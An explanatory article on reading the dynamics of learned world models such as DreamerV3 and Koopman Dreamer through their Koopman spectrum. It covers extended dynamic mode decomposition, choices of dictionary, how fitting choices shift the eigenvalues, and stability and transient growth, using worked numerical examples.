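# Reading the dynamics of a learned world model from its Koopman spectrum

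## What is a Koopman operator, and how does it apply to a learned world model?

A world model is a learned model that predicts future states of an environment, and often rewards, from the current state and an action. Engineers build these models so that a robot controller or a game-playing agent can practise on predicted experience, which takes fewer resources than practising in the real environment. The predictions usually come from a neural network, and it is hard to tell directly from the network's weights whether a small error will fade or grow over many steps, how long a piece of information will last, or whether the predictions will fall into a cycle.

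The Koopman operator comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change by a fixed rule. It represents a nonlinear rule as a linear one by acting on functions of the state instead of the state itself. Linear rules are much easier to analyse because their eigenvalues, a list of numbers, determine how quickly each part of the motion decays or grows and whether it oscillates. A Koopman analysis of a world model is an attempt to find these eigenvalues, called the Koopman spectrum, for the rule the model has learned.

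### The parts of a world model

The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* credits Ha and Schmidhuber with bringing the idea into deep learning. They trained agents entirely inside an environment that the model generated, and the resulting policies carried over to the real one. Much of the later work uses an architecture called the recurrent state-space model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as the workhorse of the field. DreamerV3 is a standard example. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran it with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots.

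DreamerV3 represents the current situation by a latent state, a vector of internal numbers with two parts. The first part, hₜ, is a memory. The second, zₜ, is a set of discrete choices that the model draws at random from probabilities it has computed. With oₜ for the observation at time t (a camera image, say) and aₜ for the action, the core of the model is three lines:

```
memory update:        hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
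encoder:              zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
dynamics predictor:   ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
```

The memory update is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same hₜ. The encoder then combines the memory with the new observation to produce zₜ. The dynamics predictor estimates zₜ from the memory alone, and training pushes its estimates towards the encoder's output. Other small networks, called prediction heads, take hₜ and zₜ and output the expected reward, the chance that the episode continues and a reconstruction of the observation.

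The model needs the dynamics predictor when it has no observations. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the paper on the previous version of Dreamer, explains that because the predictor works without the next image, an agent can learn from sequences of predicted states alone. In such a sequence, called a rollout, the model uses its own guess ẑₜ and an action to compute the next memory, guesses again from that memory, and repeats. DreamerV3's policy learns from rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images of a maze or a four-legged robot, plus the full list of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames.

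*Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the deterministic part of the state, the memory, to carry history over long horizons, and the stochastic part, zₜ, to absorb corrections from the current observation and local effects that the model has not captured. The memory update is therefore the natural place to look for long-run behaviour, but it is not the whole transition, because each draw of zₜ feeds into the next memory.

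The same three equations already appear in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, and DreamerV3 kept them in 2023. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues), a peer-reviewed account of DreamerV3, appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, has a new objective and architecture (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The older design still matters for Koopman analysis because Li and colleagues built their 2026 model on DreamerV3.

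### Why the weights are hard to read

Suppose a fixed policy chooses the actions, and let x be the complete latent state and F the transition, so that x becomes F(x) after one step. If F were linear, each step would multiply x by a matrix A, and t steps would multiply it by Aᵗ. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A would then completely describe the motion. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton et al., 2021) makes this point when contrasting linear with nonlinear systems.

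A neural transition has no such shortcut. The memory update in a recurrent state-space model is in practice a gated recurrent unit, a small network that replaces each memory entry with a blend of its old value and a new candidate value. The network recomputes the blending proportion at every step from the current state and input, so the weights don't contain a fixed rate at which an entry's old value decays. After fifty steps, the result depends on fifty blends, each of which depended on the one before. Differentiating F at a single state gives a matrix, but that matrix approximates F only near that state.

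Li and colleagues point out that in common neural transitions, contraction, persistence and oscillation emerge from data and optimisation, with no parameter that sets them directly. This makes long-horizon behaviour hard to diagnose and regulate, though they add that it isn't evidence that such transitions are unstable. The difficulty matters because errors compound over a rollout and the policy learns from the rollout.

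### The operator

An observable is any function that assigns a number to a state. For example, the value of the third memory unit, the square of that value, and the predicted reward are all observables. The term comes from quantum mechanics and does not refer to the observations (images, sensor readings) that a world model receives.

The Koopman operator, 𝒦, takes an observable f and returns another observable, whose value at x is the value that f will have one step later:

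```
(𝒦f)(x) = f(F(x))
```

If F halves a number and f squares it, then 𝒦f is the function (x/2)², or x²/4. The operator is linear, and the proof takes one line. For any observables f and g and any numbers α and β,

```
(𝒦(αf + βg))(x) = αf(F(x)) + βg(F(x)) = α(𝒦f)(x) + β(𝒦g)(x)
```

The proof uses no property of F, so the Koopman operator is linear however nonlinear F is, whether F describes a pendulum or is a network with a billion weights.

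The drawback is that F acts on points with finitely many coordinates, while 𝒦 acts on functions, and no finite list of numbers can specify an arbitrary function. Brunton and colleagues describe this as trading a finite-dimensional state space for an infinite-dimensional function space. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, call the two descriptions equivalent, so using 𝒦 does not remove the difficulty of F.

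To compute with 𝒦, one therefore looks for a small set of observables with closure, meaning that the next value of each observable is a weighted sum of the current values of all of them. Describing a state by the values of such a set is called a lifting, and the weights form a finite matrix called the Koopman matrix. Most sets of observables do not have closure. For example, under the map x → 0.9x − x², predicting x requires x², predicting x² requires x³ and x⁴, and the highest power keeps doubling, so no finite set of powers of x is enough.

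Dreamer draws its next state at random, so 𝒦f at x becomes the average of f over the possible next states, which is how Mezić and colleagues define the operator for systems with noise. Averaging is linear, so the argument above still holds. But the operator now tracks averages over many rollouts, and an oscillation can fade in the average just because the rollouts drift out of phase, even if each one keeps oscillating at full strength.

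### Eigenfunctions and modes

Among all observables a few behave in an especially simple way. An eigenfunction φ is an observable, not zero everywhere, that the operator only multiplies by a fixed number λ, its eigenvalue:

```
φ(F(x)) = λφ(x) for every state x,   and so   φ(xₜ) = λᵗφ(x₀)
```

An eigenfunction with λ = 0.5 halves in value at every step, from any starting state. If the absolute value of λ exceeds one, the eigenfunction grows. A complex λ rotates the eigenfunction's value around the origin of the complex plane by a fixed angle per step, which appears as an oscillation in real-valued quantities. A conserved quantity is an eigenfunction with λ = 1, and Brunton and colleagues give the energy of a frictionless particle in a double well as an example. The constant function also has λ = 1 in every system, so an eigenvalue of exactly one does not by itself show that a model has learned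 a meaningful conserved quantity.

The product of two Koopman eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, provided that the space of observables contains it. If φ₁ and φ₂ have eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, then one step multiplies φ₁φ₂ by λ₁λ₂. So if 0.9 is an eigenvalue, its powers 0.81, 0.729 and so on are too, and a system may have fewer separate processes than Koopman eigenvalues.

Usually one wants to follow some vector of quantities g(x), such as the latent state itself or the pixels of the decoded image. If a weighted sum of eigenfunctions can express g, with a constant vector vⱼ as the weight on φⱼ, then its whole future follows:

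```
g(xₜ) = Σⱼ λⱼᵗ φⱼ(x₀) vⱼ
```

This is the Koopman mode decomposition, and the vector vⱼ is an eigenmode, or Koopman mode. The eigenvalue determines how fast each term grows or decays and how fast it oscillates. The number φⱼ(x₀) measures how strongly the starting state excites the term, and the mode is the resulting pattern across the quantities in g. For decoded images, the pattern has the shape of an image; for the latent state, it is a set of unit activities that rise and fall together. Mezić and colleagues stress that eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are properties of the operator, while the modes depend on which quantities are chosen for g. In some systems, including chaotic ones, the sum is incomplete and an integral over a continuous part of the spectrum must be added.

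### An example that works exactly

A map with two state variables shows all of this without approximation:

```
x₁ → 0.9 x₁
x₂ → 0.5 x₂ + x₁²
```

The square makes it nonlinear. Lift the state to three observables, (x₁, x₂, x₁²). The first becomes 0.9 times itself. The second becomes half of itself plus the third. The third becomes (0.9x₁)², or 0.81 times itself. The set closes, and the Koopman matrix is

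```
      | 0.9   0     0    |
K  =  | 0     0.5   1    |
      | 0     0     0.81 |
```

All the entries below the diagonal are zero, so the eigenvalues stand on the diagonal: 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. Two of the eigenfunctions are obvious, x₁ with eigenvalue 0.9 and x₁² with eigenvalue 0.81 (an instance of the product rule). The one for 0.5 takes a line of algebra. Plain x₂ will not do, because x₁² keeps leaking into it. Try φ = x₂ + c·x₁² with an unknown constant c. One step turns this into 0.5x₂ + (1 + 0.81c)x₁², and for the result to equal half of φ, the constant must satisfy 1 + 0.81c = 0.5c. Hence c = −1/0.31, about −3.226, and

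```
φ(x) = x₂ − 3.226 x₁²
```

halves at every step. Starting from the state (1, 1), φ is −2.226. The next state is (0.9, 1.5), where φ is −1.113, and the one after is (0.81, 1.56), where φ is −0.556.

Writing the state in terms of the eigenfunctions gives the mode decomposition, with x₁ and x₂ on the right standing for the starting values:

```
state at time t  =  0.9ᵗ · x₁ · (1, 0)
                 +  0.5ᵗ · (x₂ − 3.226 x₁²) · (0, 1)
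                 +  0.81ᵗ · x₁² · (0, 3.226)
```

The lifting reveals a decay factor of 0.81 that appears in neither of the original equations. The effect of x₂'s starting value halves at each step, as the coefficient 0.5 suggests, but x₂ also includes a contribution from x₁ that decays more slowly, by a factor of 0.81 per step, and soon dominates. Starting from (1, 1), x₂ is still 0.390 after ten steps, whereas the usual linearisation around the origin predicts 0.001 because it drops the x₁² term.

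The function φ is zero on the curve x₂ = 3.226x₁². A state on this curve stays on it, and any other state halves its vertical distance from the curve at each step, then moves slowly along it towards the origin. Brunton and colleagues work through the continuous-time counterpart, dx₁/dt = μx₁ and dx₂/dt = λ(x₂ − x₁²), which they take from Tu and colleagues. The same three observables form a closed linear system, and the corresponding eigenfunction is x₂ − b·x₁² with b = λ/(λ − 2μ).

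In this example, the right third observable was easy to guess, and adding it was enough to close the lifting. For a trained network with hundreds of latent dimensions, there is no obvious choice of observables, and there is little reason to expect any small set of them to close exactly under the network's dynamics.

### Built-in models and fitted surrogates

Bernard Koopman introduced the operator in 1931 for Hamiltonian systems, the energy-conserving systems of classical mechanics, and he and John von Neumann extended the theory to continuous spectra a year later. The 1931 paper was central to von Neumann's and Birkhoff's proofs of the ergodic theorem, a result on long-run averages. In 2005 Igor Mezić introduced the mode decomposition, and he and his collaborators extended the theory to systems that lose energy. In 2009 Rowley and colleagues connected the decomposition with dynamic mode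 decomposition, an algorithm that Schmid had devised for fluid flows, which made the theory practical to apply to data. Researchers later used neural networks to find the observables, and Lusch, Kutz and Brunton published one such method in 2018. In the common approach, as Mezić and colleagues describe it, an encoder, a decoder and a matrix are trained together so that the encoded state advances linearly. They note that this closely resembles JEPA, Yann LeCun's world-model design, which predicts in an abstract representation space instead of in pixels.

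Koopman matrices now meet world models in two quite different ways, and the word "spectrum" refers to a different object in each.

In a built-in Koopman model, the matrix is part of the model's own transition. In *Efficient Dynamics Modeling in Interactive Environments with Koopman Theory* (2023), Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues encode the environment's state as a complex vector x and the action as a vector u, and predict the next latent state as Kx + Lu, with K diagonal. Because the transition has no other terms, the diagonal entries of K, which are its eigenvalues, fully determine how the latent state moves when the encoded action is zero. The nonlinearity is in the encoders and the decoder, so the encoder has to find coordinates in which the environment moves almost linearly. If it fails, the eigenvalues are still exactly those of the model, but they are a poor guide to the environment.

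Koopman Dreamer is a less tidy case. Li and colleagues replaced DreamerV3's memory update with a sum of four terms (in slightly simplified notation):

```
hₜ₊₁ = clip( A hₜ + B aₜ + H(hₜ, aₜ) + C zₜ )
```

The matrix A consists of two-by-two blocks, each of which rotates a pair of memory entries by a learned angle θ and scales it by a learned radius ρ. Its eigenvalues are ρ(cos θ ± i sin θ), which can be read directly from the parameters. The design confines every radius to a chosen interval, from 0.85 to 0.95 in the main control experiments. This spectrum describes only A. In the full transition, the term H also makes the effect of an action depend on the current state, C brings in the random draw, and the clip function squashes large values. Even with all actions at zero, the full transition differs from A because the probabilities behind zₜ depend on hₜ, so the memory also acts on itself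 through zₜ. Li and colleagues state that their constraint applies only to A and does not guarantee the global stability of the full controlled system.

To fit a surrogate, an analyst starts with a trained nonlinear network, such as an ordinary DreamerV3. The analyst runs the network, records its latent states, chooses a dictionary of observables, and estimates the matrix that best maps their values at one step to their values at the next. The network stays unchanged and does not use the matrix. The resulting spectrum belongs to an approximation of the network that depends on the dictionary and on which states the analyst recorded.

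The two-variable map shows how much this can matter. We can use it in place of the network and fit a two-by-two matrix to x₁ and x₂ by least squares, leaving out x₁². If the recorded states lie on an even grid centred on the origin, the effect of x₁² averages out and the fitted eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. If they come from late in the rollouts, where x₂ is almost exactly 3.226x₁², the same map gives fitted eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.81. An analyst with only the second sample would miss the fast mode, whose eigenvalue is 0.5, even though it governs how quickly the map recovers after x₂ is disturbed.

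## How is a finite matrix obtained from a trained model?

A built-in Koopman model already contains its matrix. For any other network, the standard method of fitting a surrogate is extended dynamic mode decomposition (extended DMD). *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) poses this as a least-squares problem that requires only pairs of successive states and a dictionary of observables, not the network's weights.

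### From recorded states to eigenvalues

The analyst runs the trained model and stores pairs (xₘ, yₘ), where xₘ is a latent state and yₘ is the state one step later. For a Dreamer-style model, x should contain both the memory hₜ and the discrete part zₜ. If the model receives observations during the recording, the encoder corrects zₜ at every step, and the pairs describe the model and its environment together. Pairs from rollouts without observations describe the model's own transition. Williams and colleagues show that if this transition is random, the same algorithm approximates the averaged version of the operator. The simplest recordings use a fixed policy, which makes the actions part of the transition rule. A fit that treats actions as separate inputs needs extra terms.

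Next comes the dictionary. Let Ψ(x) be the row of values that its N functions ψ₁, …, ψ_N take at x. The aim is to find the N-by-N matrix K for which Ψ(xₘ)K comes closest to Ψ(yₘ), in total squared error over all M pairs. The solution is

```
G = (1/M) Σₘ Ψ(xₘ)* Ψ(xₘ)
A = (1/M) Σₘ Ψ(xₘ)* Ψ(yₘ)
K = G⁺ A
```

The star denotes the transpose, or the conjugate transpose if the values are complex, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever G has one. Entry (i, j) of G is the average product of ψᵢ and ψⱼ over the recorded states, and entry (i, j) of A is the average product of ψᵢ now and ψⱼ one step later. Multiplying by G⁺ corrects for overlap between dictionary functions, just as regression corrects for correlated predictors. If the dictionary values are written as a column instead of a row, the equation uses the transpose of K, which has the same eigenvalues.

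An eigenvector ξ with Kξ = λξ gives an approximate eigenfunction φ(x) = Ψ(x)ξ, because Ψ(y)ξ ≈ Ψ(x)Kξ = λΨ(x)ξ. Finding the modes requires a second regression, which fits a matrix B so that x ≈ Ψ(x)B. If the dictionary includes the latent coordinates, B selects them. The mode for λ is then wB, where w is the left eigenvector (wK = λw), scaled so that wξ = 1. To see the mode as an image, the analyst can decode a typical latent state with and without a small multiple of the mode added and subtract the two images, or fit B to predict pixels instead of x.

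The last step is to test forecasts on rollouts that the fit did not use. Starting from x₀, the forecast is

```
x̂ₜ = Ψ(x₀) Kᵗ B
```

Holding out whole rollouts is better than holding out random pairs, because neighbouring steps of one rollout can be almost identical, and a random split would put near-copies in both the training and held-out sets. Mondal and colleagues tested their built-in model on 50,000 held-out sequences of 100 steps, giving it only the starting state and the actions.

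Many published checks are easier to pass. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, applied the procedure to trained recurrent networks. They compressed the hidden states with a singular value decomposition, fitted a matrix between successive steps, and measured the relative error of the predicted states. Their formula predicts each state from the network's true state one step earlier, so errors cannot accumulate.

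A different problem arises when the forecast maps back to the original state space at every step. *Koopman-informed recurrent neural networks* (Bolager, Čukarska and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that lifts the state, multiplies by K, projects back to the state and lifts again. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but unless the dictionary is closed under the dynamics, the repeated lifting makes the forecast nonlinear, and the eigenvalues of K no longer determine its long-run behaviour. A test of the spectrum therefore has to apply K repeatedly in the lifted space.

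### Using the latent state itself as the dictionary

In plain dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), the dictionary contains only the state coordinates. If X holds the recorded states as columns and Y their successors, the fitted matrix is YX⁺. Williams and colleagues prove that extended DMD with this dictionary gives the same eigenvalues and modes as DMD, and they compare DMD to a one-term Taylor expansion. DMD works well close to a stable fixed point, where a linear approximation is accurate.

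The map x₁ → 0.9x₁, x₂ → 0.5x₂ + x₁² shows what goes wrong further out. The full dictionary (x₁, x₂, x₁²) gives the eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. Now leave out x₁², and draw x₁ and x₂ independently and evenly from the interval between −1 and 1. Each has mean square 1/3, and the two are uncorrelated, so

```
      | 1/3   0  |          | 0.3   0  |              | 0.9   0  |
G  =  |          |     A =  |          |     K = G⁻¹A = |          |
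      |  0   1/3 |          |  0   1/6 |              |  0   0.5 |
```

The term x₁² contributes nothing to A. Its average product with x₁ is the average of x₁³, which is zero by symmetry. Its average product with x₂ is also zero, because x₂ is positive as often as negative whatever x₁ is. The fit therefore recovers 0.9 and 0.5 exactly, but not 0.81.

The forecast of x₂ is wrong by exactly x₁² after one step. From the state (1, 1), the forecasts for the next three steps are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while the true values are 1.5, 1.56 and 1.44. More data would not correct this, because the dictionary does not contain x₁². Williams and colleagues show that as the number of pairs M grows, K converges to the best approximation available within the dictionary, weighted by how often each region of state space appears in the recording. Only the sampling error shrinks, in proportion to 1/√M.

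Adding a constant function to the dictionary improves one-step accuracy but makes the long-run prediction worse. The fit can then add the average of x₁², which is 1/3, to every prediction of x₂, and the mean squared one-step error falls from 0.2 to 0.089. But the repeated forecast x₂ → 0.5x₂ + 1/3 settles at 2/3, while the true map goes to zero. Only a multi-step test would detect this problem.

### Polynomials, kernels and delays

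One remedy is a larger dictionary. Polynomials are easy to interpret and include the missing x₁², but their number grows quickly. A latent state with 512 coordinates has 131,841 polynomial terms of degree two or less, so K would have more than 17 billion entries. Including degree three raises the number of terms to over 22 million.

Other fixed dictionaries avoid this growth by letting the analyst choose the number of functions. Each radial basis function depends on the distance from a centre, and Williams and colleagues place the centres by clustering the data. They suggest radial basis functions for irregularly shaped regions and Hermite polynomials for normally distributed data, but call the best choice an open question. Bolager and colleagues use randomly generated neurons as the dictionary. For each neuron, they draw a pair of recorded states, favouring pairs whose successors differ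 a lot relative to the distance between the states. They then point the neuron's weights along the line between the two states. The neurons therefore concentrate where the dynamics change fastest. Only the outer matrices need fitting, which linear least squares can do.

*A Kernel-Based Approach to Data-Driven Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2014) reformulates extended DMD for systems with many state variables. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the inner product of two states' dictionary values without computing those values. For example, (1 + x·z)² is the inner product of all polynomial terms up to degree two, with suitable weights. For the 512-dimensional state, it takes one dot product instead of 131,841 multiplications. The method uses matrices whose size depends on the number of recorded pairs, and it gives the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full dictionary. However, each eigenfunction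 becomes a weighted sum over recorded states, which is harder to interpret than a short polynomial.

Time delays add past values to the dictionary. In the two-variable map, the previous value of x₂ can replace the missing square. The square of x₁ at the previous step must have been the current x₂ minus half of the previous x₂, and it has since shrunk by a factor of 0.81. Substituting this into the map gives

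```
x₂(t+1) = 1.31 x₂(t) − 0.405 x₂(t−1)
```

This rule is linear and exact, and its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.81. A recording of x₂ alone, with one delay, therefore gives the decay factor that DMD did not recover from both coordinates.

Delays are most useful when the analyst can record only part of the state, such as a predicted reward. Takeishi, Kawahara and Yairi (2017), in *Learning Koopman Invariant Subspaces for Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, cite Takens's theorem, which states that a window of past measurements preserves the structure of the state space if the number of entries is more than twice the state's dimension. They learn a weighted combination of past measurements instead of choosing the lags by hand. They also found delays useful when they could measure the full state, because the longer input made it easier to learn many observables.

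Using too many delays also causes problems. If the dictionary contains x₂ at three successive times, the exact rule makes one entry a combination of the other two. G then has no inverse, and using the pseudoinverse gives the eigenvalues 0.5, 0.81 and a meaningless 0. If a recording has 100 steps of one number and the window holds 50 past values, there are only 50 equations for 50 unknown weights. Such a fit can reproduce almost any sequence, including random numbers, and its eigenvalues describe the recording instead of the model.

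### How the fitting choices move the spectrum

Truncation removes redundant directions. The analyst computes a singular value decomposition of the recorded states, keeps the r directions with the most variance, and fits K to those. This limits the number of eigenvalues to r, but a direction's variance is a poor guide to how quickly it decays. For example, one of two independent memory entries might have variance 100 and lose half its value each step, while the other has variance 1 and loses 1 percent. Keeping only the leading direction preserves 99 percent of the variance and returns the single eigenvalue 0.5, but it discards the slow entry, which is the only one that still matters after fifty steps.

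A ridge penalty stabilises the fit more smoothly by replacing G⁺ with (G + γI)⁻¹ for some γ > 0. In the two-variable example, each coordinate has variance 1/3. Setting γ to a tenth of that divides both eigenvalues by 1.1, so 0.9 becomes 0.82 and the half-life of that component falls from 6.6 steps to 3.5. The effect is larger for directions with little variance. If the variance of an isolated coordinate equals γ, its fitted eigenvalue is half the true one, so a persistent memory with eigenvalue 0.99 would appear to fade within a few steps. An analyst who makes claims about memory should therefore report how the eigenvalues change with γ.

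When the dictionary closes, recording every fifth step raises each eigenvalue to the fifth power, so 0.9 becomes 0.59 and 0.5 becomes 0.03. To compare recordings made at different intervals, Williams and colleagues convert a per-sample eigenvalue μ into a rate, ln(μ)/Δt, where Δt is the time between samples. The conversion cannot recover full turns that an oscillation completes between samples. A component with a period of four steps makes one and a quarter turns between recordings five steps apart. This looks the same as a quarter turn, so the analyst would infer a period of 20 steps.

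If the dictionary is not closed under the dynamics, even the estimated decay rate can depend on the interval between paired states. Suppose the recorded number is the sum of two independent entries with equal variance at the start of each pair, one multiplied by 0.9 per step and the other by 0.5. Fitting one eigenvalue to consecutive steps gives 0.7. Fitting it to steps ten apart gives 0.175, which corresponds to 0.84 per step, because the faster-decaying entry has almost vanished by then. Neither 0.7 nor 0.84 is an eigenvalue of the underlying system. Refitting at two intervals and comparing the per-step rates is therefore a quick way to detect a missing observable.

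The interval matters for built-in models too. Mondal and colleagues parametrise their matrix K by continuous-time rates and compute the one-step matrix as exp(ΔtK), with Δt learned in training. Converting a rate, such as their default starting value of −0.2, into a per-step decay factor therefore requires knowing Δt.

### Learning the dictionary

Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, trained a neural network to find the observables, partly because fixed dictionaries lead to models of very high dimension. With E for the encoder, D for the decoder and E(x) written as a column, the three main losses are

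```
reconstruction:           ‖ xₜ − D(E(xₜ)) ‖²
linear one-step:          ‖ E(xₜ₊₁) − K E(xₜ) ‖²
multi-step prediction:    ‖ xₜ₊ₘ − D(Kᵐ E(xₜ)) ‖²     for m = 1, 2, …, S
```

Lusch and colleagues checked predictions up to S = 30 steps ahead and extended the linear loss to many steps by replacing K with Kᵐ. In an analysis of a world model, xₜ is the model's latent state, so this encoder is a second one on top of the model's own.

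Training on the linear loss alone can produce a useless encoder. An encoder that maps every state to the same non-zero vector, with K equal to the identity matrix, makes this loss exactly zero. Every eigenvalue is then one, which would suggest perfect memory, although the coordinates contain no information about the state. Takeishi and colleagues point out that minimising the regression error can produce such constant functions, and they add a reconstruction loss to prevent it. A decoder that receives the same vector for every state can output only one state, so the reconstruction error stays large. However, the reconstruction loss does not fix the scale of the encoder's output. Shrinking that output by a factor of 100 cuts the linear loss by a factor of 10,000 without making the motion any more linear, and the decoder can undo the shrinkage. The linear error is therefore meaningful only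 relative to the spread of the encoded states.

Lusch and colleagues train K alongside the networks. Takeishi and colleagues instead compute it from the encoded data by least squares and train the observables to reduce the remaining error. They prove that some matrix makes this error zero at every state if and only if the observables have closure.

Lusch and colleagues tested their method on the continuous-time counterpart of the two-variable map, with rates −0.05 and −1. They trained the network on trajectories from 5,000 random starting points, with 5,000 more each for validation and testing. It learned one linear and one quadratic eigenfunction, as the algebra predicts, and the correct rates. Its error was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the training set and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ on the test set, so it hardly overfitted.

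This network works without an eigenvalue for x₁². For the discrete map, an encoder can likewise output y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ − 3.226x₁², which advance exactly by factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and the decoder recovers x₂ as y₂ + 3.226y₁². The forecasts are perfect, even though the matrix has the same two eigenvalues as the DMD fit that got x₂ badly wrong. The predictions still contain the decay factor of 0.81 because the decoder squares y₁, which shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step. With a nonlinear decoder, the eigenvalues of K therefore do not include every rate at which the predicted state can change, and a mode is no longer one fixed pattern in that state.

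Some systems do not fit a small fixed matrix. A frictionless pendulum swings more slowly as its energy increases, so it has a continuous range of frequencies. Lusch and colleagues handled this with an auxiliary network that sets the eigenvalues according to the current encoded state. The model then needs only two coordinates, but its matrix is different for each energy level, so no single list of eigenvalues describes the model.

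### What a learned lifting has to retain

Reconstruction rules out a constant encoding, but an encoder can still lose much of the information needed for long forecasts. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Information Shapes Koopman Representation*, analyse this loss with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let zₙ be the encoded state. They show that

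```
I(xₙ₋₁; xₙ)  ≥  I(zₙ₋₁; xₙ)  ≥  I(zₙ₋₁; zₙ)
```

The left-hand side is the information the current state contains about the next one, and the right-hand side is the part of that information that remains after encoding and one linear step. The paper's upper bound on rollout error grows with the difference between these two quantities, summed over all steps, plus a term for imperfect training.

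They then divide the information in zₜ about the current state into three parts, according to which eigenvalues it corresponds to, if any. Information that persists over many steps corresponds to eigenvalues with absolute value close to one. Information from the latest state that soon fades corresponds to eigenvalues well inside the unit circle. The rest, such as noise, can't be predicted from the past and corresponds to no eigenvalue, so the encoder can discard it.

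They derive three requirements from this. Temporal coherence means encoded states remain informative about their neighbours in time. Structural consistency means the encoded state advances linearly. Predictive sufficiency means the encoding keeps enough modes to reconstruct the future. Temporal coherence conflicts with predictive sufficiency because, when the total variance is limited, maximising mutual information over time puts the variance into the few most persistent directions and can eliminate the others.

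To counteract this, Cheng and colleagues reward high von Neumann entropy in the encoded states. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along principal direction i, the entropy is S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and exp(S) is an effective number of dimensions. Four directions with equal variance give exp(S) = 4. If one direction has 97 percent of the variance and the other three have 1 percent each, exp(S) is 1.18.

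Their pendulum experiment shows what each term does. The encoder received images of a pendulum, whose true state is an angle, which forms a circle, and a velocity, which forms a line. Without the mutual-information term, the encoded states scattered with no recognisable shape. Without the consistency term, the shape collapsed. Without the entropy term, the encoding kept the circle but lost most of the velocity information.

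Collapse also appeared in the spectrum. On simulated flow past an obstacle, which settles into a repeating cycle, some eigenvalues of a standard Koopman autoencoder fell towards zero and its predictions drifted off the cycle. Its normalised error after 50 steps was 0.233, compared with 0.138 for the new method. A specialised model for chaotic systems had an error of 0.137, so similar accuracy is possible without the information terms.

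An eigenvalue near zero in a learned lifting may therefore reflect a coordinate that training left unused rather than a process that decays quickly in the system. Conversely, the mutual-information term rewards persistent modes, so a strong weight on it can fill the spectrum with eigenvalues near one. That is appropriate for a flow known to repeat, but when a world model's memory is in question, the analyst would have to refit with different loss weights and see which slow modes remain.

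## What do the eigenvalues say about stability?

Suppose a lifted state z advances by a fixed matrix, zₜ₊₁ = Kzₜ. If every eigenvalue of K has an absolute value below one, z shrinks to zero from any starting point. If any eigenvalue has an absolute value above one, z grows exponentially from almost any starting point. The only exceptions are starting points with exactly zero weight on the growing mode, and in practice rounding errors soon add some weight there. The usual summary of stability is therefore the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues.

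A spectral radius of exactly one leaves the question open. When a puck slides without friction, its position increases by its velocity at each step and its velocity stays the same:

```
      | 1   1 |              | 1   t |
K  =  |       |       Kᵗ  =  |       |
      | 0   1 |              | 0   1 |
```

Both eigenvalues of the puck's matrix are one, yet the position grows in proportion to t. The identity matrix has the same two eigenvalues but leaves every state unchanged. They behave differently because the identity has two independent eigenvectors and the puck's matrix has only one. If an eigenvalue on the unit circle repeats k times and has only one independent eigenvector, the growth is proportional to t^(k − 1).

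In a continuous-time model, dz/dt = Kz, decay requires every eigenvalue μ of K to have a negative real part. Sampling the model every Δt seconds gives the eigenvalues for each step, λ = exp(μΔt). The imaginary part of μ changes only the angle of λ, so |λ| is below one exactly when the real part of μ is negative. For example, μ = −0.5 per second, sampled every 0.1 seconds, gives λ ≈ 0.951.

Absolute values close to one are hard to judge by eye, so it helps to convert them into half-lives:

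```
half-life in steps  =  ln 2 / (−ln |λ|)

|λ| = 0.95      13.5 steps
|λ| = 0.99      69 steps
|λ| = 0.999     693 steps
```

Increasing an eigenvalue's magnitude from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the half-life ten times longer, so a small fitting error can greatly change the conclusion about memory. For magnitudes above one, the same formula without the minus sign gives a doubling time, which is about 70 steps for 1.01. The effect of such an eigenvalue depends on the horizon. A factor of 1.01 per step compounds to 17 percent growth over the 16-step rollouts that train DreamerV3's policy, but multiplies the mode by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

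### Growth before decay

A spectral radius below one guarantees that z eventually decays, but puts no limit on how large z becomes first. Consider

```
      | 0.9   10  |              | 0.9ᵗ   10t · 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ |
A  =  |           |       Aᵗ  =  |                     |
      |  0    0.9 |              |  0         0.9ᵗ     |
```

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, which gives a half-life of 6.6 steps. But starting from (0, 1), the first coordinate jumps to 10 after one step and climbs to about 38.7 at steps 9 and 10. It is still 32.9 at step 16 and does not drop below 1 until step 63. If a policy is trained on 16-step rollouts from this starting point, the rollouts end long before the state shrinks back to its original size.

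The cause is easier to see if we change the lower 0.9 to 0.8. The matrix then has two eigenvectors, (1, 0) with eigenvalue 0.9 and (−100, 1) with eigenvalue 0.8, which point in almost opposite directions. The start (0, 1) is the second eigenvector plus 100 times the first, so two components of length about 100 almost cancel. Both components shrink at every step, but the one with eigenvalue 0.8 shrinks faster, so they no longer nearly cancel, and the first coordinate reaches 26.9 at step 6.

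In a normal matrix the eigenvectors are at right angles, so they cannot cancel like this. All other matrices are non-normal. This temporary amplification is called transient growth, and the two-variable map from the earlier sections has a mild case. All its Koopman eigenvalues are below one, but from the state (1, 1) its second variable rises for two steps before falling.

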